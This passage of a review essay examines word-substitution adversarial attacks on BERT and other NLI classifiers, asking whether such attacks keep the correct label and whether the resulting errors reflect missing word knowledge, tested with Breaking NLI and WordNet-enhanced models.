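Here *r*(adv) is the drop in the target's confidence in the correct label, and *r*(sem) is the similarity between the old and new text, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder. The weight *α* balances the two. Training makes the sampled replacements more probable in proportion to the reward, or less probable if the reward is negative. Over many rounds, the attacker learns which tokens tend to lower this target's confidence in the correct label, and in which contexts.

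During the attack, RL-ATTACK ranks the hypothesis tokens as the earlier attacks do, by how much the target model's confidence drops when each one is removed. It then tries up to 40 suggestions for each of the top three tokens, keeping those that reduce confidence the most, until the label changes. The attack lowered BERT's accuracy to 2.03% on SNLI, 0.90% on matched MultiNLI and 0.80% on mismatched MultiNLI, using an average of 13 to 16 queries.

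These are the lowest figures for any attack on BERT that uses confidence scores, but the training explains only part of the drop. The same attack, with suggestions from a BERT without this training, reduced the target's accuracy to 5.73%, 3.00% and 2.10%. The query counts also exclude queries made during training, which Chen and colleagues consider easy to make because the attacker can practise on an offline model.

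The attack's treatment of meaning is a bigger problem for the fragility argument. For all the NLI experiments, Chen and colleagues set *α* to 1, which gives the similarity term zero weight, so the attacker is rewarded only for lowering confidence in the original label. A replacement that changes the correct label earns the same reward as a synonym that lowers confidence equally. The suggested replacements also do not come from a list of synonyms, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack has no explicit check on grammar.

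In their main NLI example, the premise is "In this network, Bin Ladin's agenda stood out", and the hypothesis is that his agenda "stood out among those people." RL-ATTACK replaced the final full stop with the letter "g", making the last word "peopleg", and BERT's prediction changed from entailment, with 92% confidence, to neutral, with 58%. A human reader would take "peopleg" for a typo and keep the label, so BERT's new answer is wrong. But the error comes from a misspelling, so it doesn't show how BERT handles words of similar meaning.

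Chen and colleagues report that their attack preserves meaning better than earlier ones, with similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.73 and only 3% to 5% of the text changed. These numbers are hard to compare with the older ones. Changing one word in an eight-word hypothesis changes 12.5% of its words, so an average of 5.1% on SNLI suggests that the calculation includes the premise. One changed word in a typical SNLI pair of about 22 words would be 4.5%. If the similarity scores also cover both sentences, the unchanged premise raises them.

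### BERT's accuracy under successive attacks

The published results for BERT, with edits to the hypothesis only, are as follows.

| Attack | Output of the model it uses | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | MultiNLI, mismatched | Queries per SNLI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic attack (2020 rerun) | Confidence | 14.7% | 21.8% | 20.9% | 613 |
| TextFooler | Confidence | 4.0% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 60 |
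| BERT-Attack | Confidence | 7.4% | 7.9% | 7.0% | 16 |
| Hard-label genetic attack (2020) | Label only | 5.2% | 5.2% | 4.1% | Not reported |
| HQA-Attack | Label only | 1.3% | 2.9% | 1.7% | Budget of 1,000 |
| RL-ATTACK | Confidence | 2.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 13 |

Small differences between the rows mean little, because published results differ even for the same attack. Chen and colleagues list BERT-Attack at 5.73% on SNLI, the same figure they give for their own untrained attacker, but Li and colleagues had reported 7.4%.

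Several research groups have brought BERT's accuracy below 10% on both datasets using quite different search methods, so the result is well established and does not depend on one algorithm. It also does not require extensive access to the model, since attackers who can make many queries need to see only the predicted label.

The fall from 14.7% to about 2% on SNLI is harder to interpret. Every attack targets a BERT classifier, so the trend does not show that NLI models have become more fragile. Better searches explain part of the fall, and the rest may come from looser limits on which words an attack can substitute. The genetic attack had to choose among four close neighbours that a language model had approved, while RL-ATTACK can insert any of about 30,000 tokens. A larger set of permitted changes includes more that make the model err, but also more that change the correct label.

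The newest attacks also provide little evidence about newer models. Liang and colleagues tested the language models Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 on sentiment and topic classification, but attacked only BERT on entailment. Chen and colleagues also attacked only BERT classifiers in their NLI experiments, eight years after BERT first appeared.

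## The case that most of these attacks are invalid

The after-attack accuracies of 1% to 15% reported for BERT on SNLI all depend on the assumption that the attacks leave the correct label unchanged. Critics argue that the attacks change the label so often that the low scores are poor evidence of how robust the models are.

NLI is especially prone to this problem. Jin and colleagues, who designed TextFooler, concede that changing a word may preserve the sentiment of a review but fundamentally alter entailment. One can use simple logic to work out which replacements are safe.

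### Which replacements keep the label

Here, one sentence is stronger than another if it entails the other but the other doesn't entail it. For example, "A girl is running" is stronger than "A kid is running", which is the weaker sentence. *P* is the premise, *H* is the original hypothesis and *H*′ is the altered one.

| Correct label | Safe replacement for *H* | Proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | A weaker or equivalent hypothesis | *P* entails *H*, and *H* entails *H*′, so *P* entails *H*′. |
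| Contradiction | A stronger or equivalent hypothesis | If *P* and *H*′ were both true, *H* would be true too, and *P* rules *H* out. |
| Neutral | In general, only an equivalent hypothesis | If *H*′ is weaker, *P* might be *H*′ itself, which leaves *H* open but entails *H*′. If *H*′ is stronger, *P* might be the denial of *H*′, which leaves *H* open but contradicts *H*′. |

The rules for entailment and contradiction also hold under NLI's looser standard, where an entailed hypothesis only has to be very probable. If *H* implies *H*′, then *H*′ is at least as probable as *H* given any premise. Weakening a very probable hypothesis therefore keeps it very probable, and strengthening a very improbable one keeps it very improbable.

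Jin and colleagues illustrate how replacing a word can change the correct label. The premise "a kid with red hat is running" entails the hypothesis "a kid is running". Changing "kid" to "girl" makes the hypothesis stronger, and the correct label becomes neutral because the kid may be a boy. The same replacement doesn't change the label of a contradiction. For example, "A kid is asleep" and "A girl is asleep" both contradict the premise. For neutral pairs, the outcome depends on the premise. If the premise were about a boy running, "A kid is running home" would be neutral, but "A girl is running home" would contradict it, assuming both sentences describe the same scene.

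Another of their examples changes "A man with headphones is biking" to "A man with headphones is motorcycle." They class this as a grammatical error, but the change would still be a problem if the grammar were fixed. Riding a bicycle doesn't entail riding a motorcycle, or the reverse, so the new hypothesis is neither stronger nor weaker than the original, and no rule guarantees that the label stays the same. If the premise describes a man on a bicycle, the correct label changes from entailment to contradiction.

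BERT-Attack's change from "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies" edited the premise, so a different rule applies. A stronger premise preserves both entailment and contradiction, because it implies everything the old premise implied and rules out everything the old premise ruled out. "Many rooms" is stronger than "some rooms", so the contradiction with "All of the rooms have balconies off of them" should remain. On a strict logical reading, "some" doesn't exclude "all", so the original pair would be neutral. "Many" doesn't exclude "all" either, so the pair would still be neutral after the change. The label stays the same on either reading, so this attack is probably valid.

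In an entailed hypothesis, it is safe to replace "girl" with "kid" but not "kid" with "girl." The attacks on BERT described so far don't check for this difference. They measure similarity, and because cosine similarity is symmetric, a similarity threshold must allow both replacements or reject both.

Whether a substitution makes a sentence stronger or weaker also depends on the rest of the sentence, because negation reverses the effect. "No girl is running" is weaker than "No kid is running." *NatLogAttack* (2023) chooses its changes using natural logic, which tracks these relations through a sentence. Some of its attacks preserve the correct label. To preserve a contradiction label, for example, the new hypothesis must entail the old one. Its label-flipping attacks change the correct label to test whether the model's prediction changes too.

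### How people label the altered pairs

Logic is enough to show that an attack can change an example's correct label, but measuring how often this happens requires human judges. Jin and colleagues took 100 SNLI examples altered to attack BERT, mixed them with the originals, and had two native English speakers label each sentence. The labels before and after the attack agreed for 85% of the examples, compared with 92% in a similar test on movie reviews.

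Taken at face value, 15% of the altered pairs had a new label. The estimate is rough, since a sample of 100 is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 77% to 91%. Some of the disagreement is probably ordinary noise, because an individual's label matches the gold label on only 89.0% of unaltered SNLI pairs. Jin and colleagues report no control for this noise.

BERT-Attack did worse on MultiNLI. Li and colleagues had three annotators label 100 original and 100 altered pairs. The majority answer matched the original label for 90% of the original pairs and 70% of the altered ones. If the annotators made ordinary mistakes at the same rate on both, about 78% of the altered pairs kept their labels. On film reviews the drop was smaller, from 91% to 85%. Li and colleagues explain that the two sentences of an NLI pair share many words, and that changing these words makes the pair harder to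 judge. They still conclude from their published examples that the changes do not mislead human judges, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 20 percentage points.

The same annotators also rated meaning, and the average score fell only from 3.9 to 3.7. High ratings for meaning are therefore weak evidence that the original labels are still correct. Such ratings remain common. *SSCAE* (2024), for example, used human ratings of meaningfulness and grammar to compare its own attack with TextFooler and BERT-Attack on mismatched MultiNLI pairs.

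Published rates of label preservation vary widely, mainly because there is no standard way to measure them, as *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) points out. In its own small test on sentences from financial news, two attacks preserved the label in 59% and 50% of cases. The two NLI tests suggest that roughly one altered pair in five or six has a different label, which is a serious flaw but well short of most attacks being invalid.

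### TextFooler under stricter limits

A more radical criticism is that the altered sentence may no longer mean the same thing. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observed that each attack had its own definition of success. They proposed that a successful example must fool the model and satisfy up to four constraints, depending on the purpose of the attack.

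- *Semantics*: the meaning stays the same. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" violates this.
- *Grammaticality*: the change introduces no errors, such as "Shall I compares thee."
- *Overlap*: the new text stays close to the old one in its characters, which rules out heavy misspelling.
- *Non-suspicion*: the text does not look altered. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but a reader would suspect it.

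Morris and colleagues then tested TextFooler and the genetic attack against these constraints, using film and business reviews. They believed earlier studies had overestimated how well attacks preserve meaning by asking whether two texts were "similar", since people call texts similar when only a few words differ. Their own judges saw the differences highlighted and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the 4 that Morris and colleagues required. LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's examples. When shown a mixture of real and altered film reviews, people classified 69.2% of them correctly.

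Morris and colleagues next built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but accepts fewer replacements. To set the limit for words, they showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. Based on the answers, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in the counter-fitted embeddings. Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's limit as 0.7, though Morris and colleagues put it at 0.5. With the word limit fixed, they generated examples at several levels of sentence similarity and collected ten ratings for each. At 0.98, the judges agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. TFAdjusted also rejects any change in which LanguageTool detects a new error.

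The effect on NLI was dramatic. The success rate against BERT fell from 94.5% to 7.2% on SNLI and from 95.1% to 14.8% on MultiNLI. To find out which limit was responsible, Morris and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version of the attack | Success on SNLI | Success on MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TFAdjusted, all limits | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Without the grammar check | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Without the sentence limit | 31.2% | 44.4% |
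| Without the word limit | 69.8% | 82.7% |

(Morris and colleagues list the full attack on MultiNLI at 14.8% in one place and 14.3% in another.)

Most of TextFooler's success on NLI therefore depends on replacement words that are not very close to the originals, while grammar makes little difference. This is consistent with the attack working by changing meanings, but also with BERT handling close synonyms well and struggling with looser paraphrases that are still valid.

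In the same study, Morris and colleagues settled part of the dispute over which attack searches better by running both searches on film reviews under identical limits. The genetic search had a higher success rate than TextFooler's, at 95.0% versus 91.1% under TextFooler's limits and 12.0% versus 10.6% under the strict ones, but it needed over 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's higher published success rate had come from looser constraints.

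### How many replacements are synonyms

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) went further in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, where they estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. They studied TextFooler, BERT-Attack and the similar methods PWWS (which takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet) and BAE (which takes suggestions from BERT). They used news articles and business reviews and did not test NLI.

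People rated individual replacements from 1 to 7, with a few surrounding words visible. For TextFooler, 24% of the replacements scored above 5, which stood for "somewhat agree" that the meaning was intact. For BERT-Attack it was 7%. Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if all its replacements were valid. If *q* is the share of valid replacements and *p*(*i*) the share of attacks that change *i* words, the share of valid attacks is approximately

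Σᵢ *p*(*i*) · *qⁱ*.

This came to about 4% for TextFooler, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

Under this formula, the result depends heavily on the number of words changed. With *q* = 0.24, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 6% if it changes two, and less than 0.1% if it changes five. TextFooler changes only about one and a half words in an SNLI hypothesis. Even with the same *q*, the share of valid attacks would therefore be several times higher than 4%, so the figure of 96% to 99% should not be applied to NLI.

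A word replacement can also change a sentence's meaning without changing its correct label. For example, a clumsy replacement can garble a sentence in a football report, but the report still belongs under sports rather than business. Hauser and colleagues require attacks to preserve meaning, which is stricter than requiring them to preserve the label. This may explain much of the gap between their 4% and the 85% label agreement that Jin and colleagues found.

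Hauser and colleagues also measured how much TextFooler gains from comparing each new version of a text with the previous one, which lets the text drift from the original. When they made it compare each version with the original instead, its success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news articles and from 90% to 49% on business reviews. The text can drift much less when an attack makes only one or two changes to a short hypothesis.

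Their conclusion leaves open where the bad replacements come from. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the lists of candidate words, mainly for attacks on a classifier of news topics. They too did not test NLI, but TextFooler and BERT-Attack build their lists in the same way for every task. For each word that TextFooler had replaced, they collected 30 candidates by each method and sorted them using WordNet. The averages per list of 30 were:

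| Type of candidate | Counter-fitted embeddings | BERT, original word visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 | 0.58 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 | 1.19 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.09 |
| Anything else | 27.22 | 27.99 |

The replacements for "team" drawn from the embeddings included "squad" and "group", but also "computer", "appliance" and "chore". An attack that tries dozens of such words and keeps whichever fools the model is not restricted to synonyms.

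The test is too strict on NLI attacks in one way, because WordNet's synonym lists leave out more general terms. Replacing "dogs" with "animals" in an entailed hypothesis preserves the entailment, but the test would count "animals" as "anything else". Chiang and Lee also did not have people assess the words in that category. Still, over 27 out of 30 candidates fall into it, including words like "appliance" for "team", so most candidates are plainly unsuitable.

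The filters do not reliably catch invalid substitutions. Chiang and Lee scored how well similarity in the embeddings separates synonyms in the right sense from other candidates, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It separated them almost perfectly from antonyms (0.98), as the embeddings were designed to do, but poorly from synonyms in the wrong sense (0.63). The score against other forms of the same word was 0.43, so raising the threshold tends to favour changes like "vote" to "voted" over true synonyms. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses to compare sentences, gave nearly the same scores to sentences with antonyms as to sentences with synonyms.

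These findings also count against TFAdjusted. Its examples on news articles often contain a wrong verb form that LanguageTool missed, such as "Chavez Recall Voted". When Chiang and Lee corrupted about 4.4 verbs per text, the checker reported only about one error. If the same happens on SNLI, some of the attacks in the 7.2% are ungrammatical. But many readers would still give the pair its original label, so a bad verb form is a weaker objection than a changed meaning.

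### What the AdvGLUE filters removed

Better evidence on NLI comes from AdvGLUE, a set of human-checked adversarial examples. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built it from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that includes MultiNLI and two other inference datasets. They concluded that around 90% of the examples generated by existing attacks either change the meaning or mislead human annotators. For MultiNLI, this figure needs closer examination.

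Wang and colleagues attacked three models: BERT, its successor RoBERTa, and a combination of several RoBERTa models. They passed every successful word-level example through four filters. The example had to fool the other two models as well, and it could change at most 15% of the words. Five crowd workers then labelled it. At least four of them had to agree, and the label they agreed on had to be the original one. The shares of successful MultiNLI examples that each filter removed were:

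| Outcome | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Average of five word-level attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did not fool the other models | 43.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Changed too many words | 45.9% | 38.6% | 39.4% |
| Fewer than four workers agreed | 6.4% | 9.8% | 8.6% |
| Workers agreed on a different label | 2.1% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| Kept | 2.5% | 3.9% | 5.6% |

Wang and colleagues rejected 94% of the examples, but human judgment accounts for only about 14 percentage points of that. Automatic filters removed about 81% of the examples before anyone had read them. An example can be valid even if it fails to fool a second model or changes one word in a six-word hypothesis, which is 17% of the sentence.

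However, the workers did not confirm the original label for most of the examples they saw. Only 11% of TextFooler's successes reached them. Of these, the workers confirmed the original label for about 22%, agreed on a different label for 19%, and failed to reach sufficient agreement on the remaining 58%. For BERT-Attack the corresponding shares were 20%, 30% and 50%. The shares given a different label are close to what the smaller tests by Jin and colleagues and by Li and colleagues imply. The larger problem is that the workers often could not agree on a label for the altered pairs.

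Some of this disagreement is unrelated to the attacks. The same workers averaged 80.4% accuracy on unaltered MultiNLI pairs. If their mistakes were independent, at least four out of five would choose the correct label for about 75% of unaltered pairs, so about a quarter would fail the test without any attack. But 75% is still far above 22%. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was also higher on unaltered pairs, at 0.62, than on TextFooler's examples, at 0.24, or BERT-Attack's, at 0.32.

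The workers also saw an unusual sample. The requirement to fool all three models probably raised the share of invalid examples, because one likely reason for all three to change their prediction is that the correct label has changed. The limit on changed words probably lowered that share. On balance, AdvGLUE supports the view that most of the altered MultiNLI pairs are invalid or ambiguous, at least among those that fool several models. It doesn't support the stronger claim that most of them have a definite new label that the model correctly predicts.

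Some of the attacks are valid. For each of the remaining examples, at least four out of five people gave the original label, while three models predicted a different one.

### Why strict limits may reject valid changes

Defenders of the fragility view can reasonably object that TFAdjusted's low success rates depend on thresholds that were not checked for NLI in the study that set them. Morris and colleagues chose the thresholds, 0.9 and 0.98, using judgments about reviews, and left SNLI and MultiNLI out of every part of the study that needed human raters.

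Even on other tasks, the similarity limits exclude good replacements. They are set where the *average* rating reached "agree", and Hauser and colleagues, who are critical of these attacks, object that people accepted some replacements with lower similarity. A limit that removes nearly all the bad replacements will also remove some good ones, and an attack needs only one good replacement per sentence to succeed.

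Sentence length makes this worse. Replacing one word hardly affects the vector for a 215-word film review, but in an eight-word hypothesis that word is an eighth of the text. Jin and colleagues found that their similarity measure became more stable above ten words. They used a different encoder from TFAdjusted's, but a threshold of 0.98 is probably not equally strict for a short caption and a long review. Removing the sentence-similarity threshold raised attack success on SNLI by a factor of about four, from 7.2% to 31.2%, but it raised success on business reviews by the same factor, from 5.3% to 22.9%, so short sentences cannot be the whole explanation.

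TFAdjusted measures sentence similarity with an encoder that may also share the target model's errors. The encoder is a BERT network fine-tuned on AllNLI, which combines SNLI and MultiNLI, and then on a dataset of similarity ratings. The target is also a BERT network, trained on SNLI or MultiNLI. If both networks make the same mistake about a synonym, the encoder may reject a valid replacement that would have exposed the target's error. Morris and colleagues did not test for this, so the size of any effect is unknown.

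Finally, the task does not require close similarity of meaning. "A girl is asleep" may replace "A kid is asleep" in a contradiction, though their meanings differ. A competent model should keep its prediction in such cases, but an attack limited to near-synonyms will seldom test this.

### BERT's accuracy on SNLI after discounting invalid changes

The two kinds of evidence lead to very different estimates of BERT's accuracy under valid attacks. Of 1,000 SNLI pairs, BERT labelled 894 correctly before TextFooler's attack and 40 after it. If 85% of the 854 successful changes preserved the label, the attack caused about 726 real errors. Counting the other 128 as correct gives BERT 168 correct answers, an accuracy of about 17%.

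TFAdjusted's success rate of 7.2% gives the other estimate. If it applied to the same 894 pairs, the attack would fool BERT on about 64 and leave 830 correct, an accuracy of 83%. The versions of TFAdjusted with one limit removed fall in between:

| Which changes count as errors | Success rate | Implied accuracy on SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of TextFooler's | 95.5% | 4% |
| 85% of TextFooler's | 81.2% | 17% |
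| TFAdjusted's, without the word limit | 69.8% | 27% |
| TFAdjusted's, without the sentence limit | 31.2% | 62% |
| TFAdjusted's, all limits | 7.2% | 83% |

The 17% estimate assumes that the agreement rate from 100 examples holds for all 854. Sampling error in that small test means the result could be anywhere from about 12% to 24%. The estimate also assumes that every disagreement between human labels is a real change of label, and that BERT's new prediction was then correct, though with three labels it could have been wrong in a different way. Most importantly, it assumes that if the first successful change to a pair was invalid, no valid one existed to be found. TextFooler stops as soon as the prediction changes, so nobody knows how many of the 128 pairs were also open to a valid attack. Correcting any of the last three assumptions would lower the estimate. Stricter judges would raise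 it, and the poor agreement among AdvGLUE's workers suggests that a larger panel might have accepted fewer than 85% of the changes.

The 83% estimate applies a success rate from one BERT model to another. This is fairly safe, since TextFooler's success rates against the two models were almost the same, at 94.5% and 95.5%. The estimate also relies on the strict limits allowing all valid changes and no invalid ones, which is a less safe assumption. If they exclude valid changes that would fool BERT, the true accuracy is lower. TFAdjusted also uses TextFooler's greedy search, which can miss combinations of words that would succeed. Undetected errors in verb forms would make the estimate too low, but they can affect only the successful attacks, which were 7.2% of the total, so correcting for them could raise BERT's accuracy to at most its original 89%.

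## The case that the models lack knowledge of word meanings

A model that changes its label when "racer" replaces "runner" may not have learned that both words can describe the same person. On this view, many successful attacks produce real errors, but the errors come from gaps in what the model has learned about particular words rather than from a general sensitivity to rewording. If so, errors should be most common for word pairs that rarely occur in the training data, and a model with access to a dictionary should make fewer of them.

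### How the Breaking NLI test works

The main evidence is Breaking NLI, a fixed test that Max Glockner, Vered Shwartz and Yoav Goldberg introduced in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*. In each of its 8,193 pairs, the premise comes from SNLI's training data, and the hypothesis is the same sentence with one word replaced, or occasionally a short phrase such as "electric guitar".

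Glockner and colleagues produced entailments by using synonyms and hypernyms (more general terms, as "animal" is for "dog"). For instance, "A little girl is very sad" became "A little girl is very unhappy". They produced contradictions by using antonyms and co-hyponyms, which are different members of one category, such as two colours or two countries. "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar".

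The replacement words came from websites for learners of English. All of them occur in SNLI's training data, though "Portugal" appears in only one example, and all have pre-trained word vectors, so the test contains no new vocabulary. A filter removed sentences in which the new word formed a two-word sequence that is rare in Wikipedia, such as "Michael Syria" when "Syria" replaces "Jordan".

Three crowd workers then judged whether the two sentences in each pair described the same event and whether the hypothesis added information. The majority's answers determined the label: contradiction for different events, neutral for the same event with new information, and entailment for the same event with nothing new. Glockner and colleagues discarded a pair if any worker marked the hypothesis as incorrect or ungrammatical. They estimated human accuracy at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on the ordinary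 SNLI test, so people find these pairs easier.

The test has 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and only 47 neutral pairs, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%. Training on SNLI, where the three labels are about equally common, does not encourage that strategy, so low scores from SNLI-trained models are still informative, though high scores are harder to interpret.

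Most of the contradictions also depend on SNLI's assumption that both sentences describe the same scene. Models can apply this assumption where it doesn't hold. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested NLI models on sentence pairs, most of them neutral, and the models wrongly labelled many of them as contradictions or entailments. Google's Gemini Ultra made far fewer such errors.

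### Scores by model and category

Glockner and colleagues tested several neural models trained on SNLI, including KIM, a version of ESIM with access to WordNet. They also tested a simple, untrained rule that looks up the original word and its replacement in WordNet. It predicts "entailment" if the replacement is a synonym or a more general term, "neutral" if it is more specific, and "contradiction" if the two words are antonyms or share a close common ancestor. *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (Talman, Yli-Jyrä and Tiedemann, 2018) later added results for InferSent.

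| Model | SNLI test | Breaking NLI | Colours | Ordinals | Planets | Synonyms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decomposable attention | 84.7% | 51.9% | 85.0% | 2.1% | 31.7% | 97.5% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% | 96.1% | 21.0% | 3.3% | 99.7% |
| InferSent | 84.5% | 65.6% | 90.6% | 7.4% | 75.0% | 99.6% |
| KIM | 88.6% | 83.5% | 98.3% | 56.6% | 5.0% | 92.1% |
| WordNet rule | – | 85.8% | 98.7% | 40.7% | 100.0% | 70.5% |

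The differences between categories are more revealing than the totals. ESIM almost always recognised that a red object is not blue, but it usually missed that "fifth" and "16th" are incompatible. Both inferences have the same form, so ESIM's trouble must lie with the words themselves. (The planets category has only 60 pairs, against more than 600 for each of the other three.)

ESIM and InferSent have the same total score, although only ESIM can compare individual words across the two sentences. InferSent did better on countries (77.2% against 25.4%), while ESIM did better on antonyms (70.4% against 51.6%). Comparing individual words evidently doesn't help much when a model hasn't learned what the comparison implies.

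The effect of adding training data depended on the dataset. Adding MultiNLI to SNLI raised ESIM's score to 74.9% and decomposable attention's to 65.8%. Adding SciTail, a smaller dataset made from science exams, raised ESIM's score only to 67.7% and slightly lowered decomposable attention's.

### Similar vectors and rare word pairs

Glockner and colleagues analyzed the contradictions in two ways to find the causes of these errors. The first analysis concerns the pretrained word vectors, which reflect the contexts in which words occur. "Fifth" and "sixteenth" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors are close together even though the words exclude each other. When two vectors are nearly identical, comparing them gives almost the same result as comparing a word with itself. Decomposable attention, which keeps these vectors fixed during training, scored 46.2% when the cosine similarity of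 the two contradicting words was between 0.5 and 0.6. Its accuracy fell steadily as similarity rose, to 20.2% above 0.9.

ESIM adjusts its word vectors during training, so it can learn to separate such words with enough examples. The second analysis counted how many contradiction pairs in the SNLI training set had the original word in the premise and its replacement in the hypothesis.

| Training contradictions with this word pair | ESIM's accuracy |
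| --- | --- |
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1–4 | 70.6% |
| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 10–49 | 92.1% |
| 50–99 | 97.5% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

Five to nine examples of two mutually exclusive words were enough for over 90% accuracy. But no dataset of sentence pairs can include several examples for all such words, and Glockner and colleagues call this way of learning word meanings very inefficient.

The table shows only a correlation, and frequent pairs such as "red" and "blue" might be easier for other reasons. *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* (Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel, 2018) provides a more direct test. It takes SNLI training contradictions that contain antonyms, such as "sunset" in the premise and "sunrise" in the hypothesis, and swaps the two words, which leaves the pair a contradiction. ESIM labelled 93.3% of the new pairs correctly, but only 60.0% of those whose antonyms never appeared in that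 order in training. It had seen all of these antonyms in the opposite order, so it had apparently learned a label for "sunset, then sunrise" without learning that the words are opposites. The result rests on only 40 pairs, though decomposable attention showed the same weakness.

However, when Sanchez Carmona and colleagues swapped words with their hypernyms, such as "footbridge" and "bridge", ESIM did no worse on unfamiliar orders (69.4%) than on the whole set (64.8%). They suggest that the pretrained word vectors already contain information about which words are more general. The lack of knowledge is therefore worse for antonyms than for hypernyms.

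### Adding WordNet to the models

If missing knowledge causes the errors, supplying it should remove them. Chen, Ling and colleagues (2017), the group that designed ESIM, tried to supply it in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge*. Their Knowledge-based Inference Model (KIM) receives five numbers for each pairing of a word in one sentence with a word in the other. Three are 1 or 0, depending on whether the words are synonyms, antonyms or co-hyponyms. The other two measure how far one word lies above or below the other in WordNet's hierarchy. If the hierarchy has *n* steps between them, the value is 1 − *n*/8, so "dog" and "canid", one step apart, get 0.875.

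Call these five numbers *r*(*i*, *j*). KIM uses them at three points in ESIM's procedure:

1. When aligning the sentences, it adds a bonus λ to the attention score of any related pair, so that *e*(*i*, *j*) = *a*(*i*) · *b*(*j*) + λ whenever *r*(*i*, *j*) is not all zeros.
2. When comparing a word with its counterpart, it includes the weighted average Σⱼ *w*(*i*, *j*) *r*(*i*, *j*), which identifies the kind of relation.
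3. When combining the comparisons into a judgment on the whole sentence, it can give more weight to words with a known relation.

In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a person standing in a wheat field and the hypothesis describes a person in a corn field. ESIM predicted entailment. KIM, which had the information that wheat and corn are both cereals, correctly predicted contradiction.

WordNet raised accuracy on Breaking NLI from 65.6% to 83.5%, but on the ordinary SNLI test by only 0.6 percentage points. The ordinary test evidently seldom requires word knowledge that ESIM lacks, so a model can score 88% on it and still confuse ordinals. WordNet helped much more on SNLI when training data was scarce. With about 4,000 training pairs, it raised accuracy from 62.4% to 72.6%, and most of this gain came from the second step.

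Even with access to WordNet, KIM scored 5.0% on planets, where the WordNet rule made no mistakes. This may be because the rule accepts a common ancestor up to two steps away, while KIM's co-hyponym feature requires the same immediate hypernym.

Li and Sethy (2019), in *Knowledge Enhanced Attention for Robust Natural Language Inference*, found a simpler method that also works for BERT. Models like BERT have several attention heads in each layer, which score pairs of words in different ways. Li and Sethy assigned one of the five WordNet relations to each of five heads, and added a constant to a head's score whenever two words stood in its relation. This requires no new parameters. On Breaking NLI, a small attention model improved from 54.1% to 79.4%, and BERT improved from 91.1% to 94.1%, which equals estimated human performance.

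The network has to learn what the extra scores mean. When Li and Sethy trained another small model without WordNet and added the scores only for the test, its accuracy rose only from 48.2% to 51.0%. BERT, despite its 94.1% accuracy, correctly labelled only 23% of the neutral pairs, or about 11 of the 47. Neutral pairs are such a small share of the test that these errors barely affect the overall score.

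### Why models that pass the synonym test fail against synonym attacks

One result seems very hard to explain if the models lack knowledge of word meanings. ESIM labelled 99.7% of the synonym pairs correctly and InferSent 99.6%. If the models have learned synonyms that well, replacing words with synonyms shouldn't fool them. Yet TextFooler, which draws its replacements from supposed synonyms, cut InferSent's accuracy on SNLI to 3.5% and was almost as effective against ESIM.

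The models may not recognise synonyms even when they label synonym examples correctly. A hypothesis in Breaking NLI repeats the premise except for one word, and Glockner and colleagues suspect that the models answered "entailment" because of this overlap. KIM's results fit this suspicion. Its accuracy was higher than ESIM's in 13 of the 14 categories but lower, at 92.1%, on synonyms, the only category in which "entailment" is always the right answer for near-identical sentences.

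Li and Sethy's results for each label also suggest that the models lack knowledge of word meanings. Their small model without WordNet found 98% of the entailments, but only 32% of its about 3,000 entailment predictions were correct. ESIM recognised 96.1% of the colour contradictions, even though those sentences overlapped just as much, so overlap alone cannot explain the errors. ESIM seems to have treated near-identical sentences as entailments unless it had learned a contrast between the two words that differed.

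An ordinary SNLI hypothesis helps the model less because a worker wrote it from scratch, so it shares fewer words with the premise. In the example from Alzantot and colleagues, the words shared by the premise and hypothesis included "runner". Replacing it with "racer" removed an exact match, so the model then needed information about how the two words are related.

Attacks also measure the worst case, while Breaking NLI measures an average, but this difference alone doesn't explain the puzzle. If a model labelled each variant correctly with probability 99.7%, independently of the others, an attack that tried 60 variants would fail 84% of the time. Attacks succeed so often that the models' accuracy on a typical variant must be much lower than 99.7%. The loss of overlap is one plausible reason. Another is that most of the candidates are not synonyms, as Chiang and Lee found.

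*MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) separates the effect of selecting changes that cause errors from the effect of word knowledge. It replaces a word that occurs in both the premise and the hypothesis with the same new word in both. If "girl" becomes "woman" in both sentences, the reasoning stays the same and does not depend on how the two words are related. The changes were not chosen to cause errors, and nearly all of those that a human annotator checked were good.

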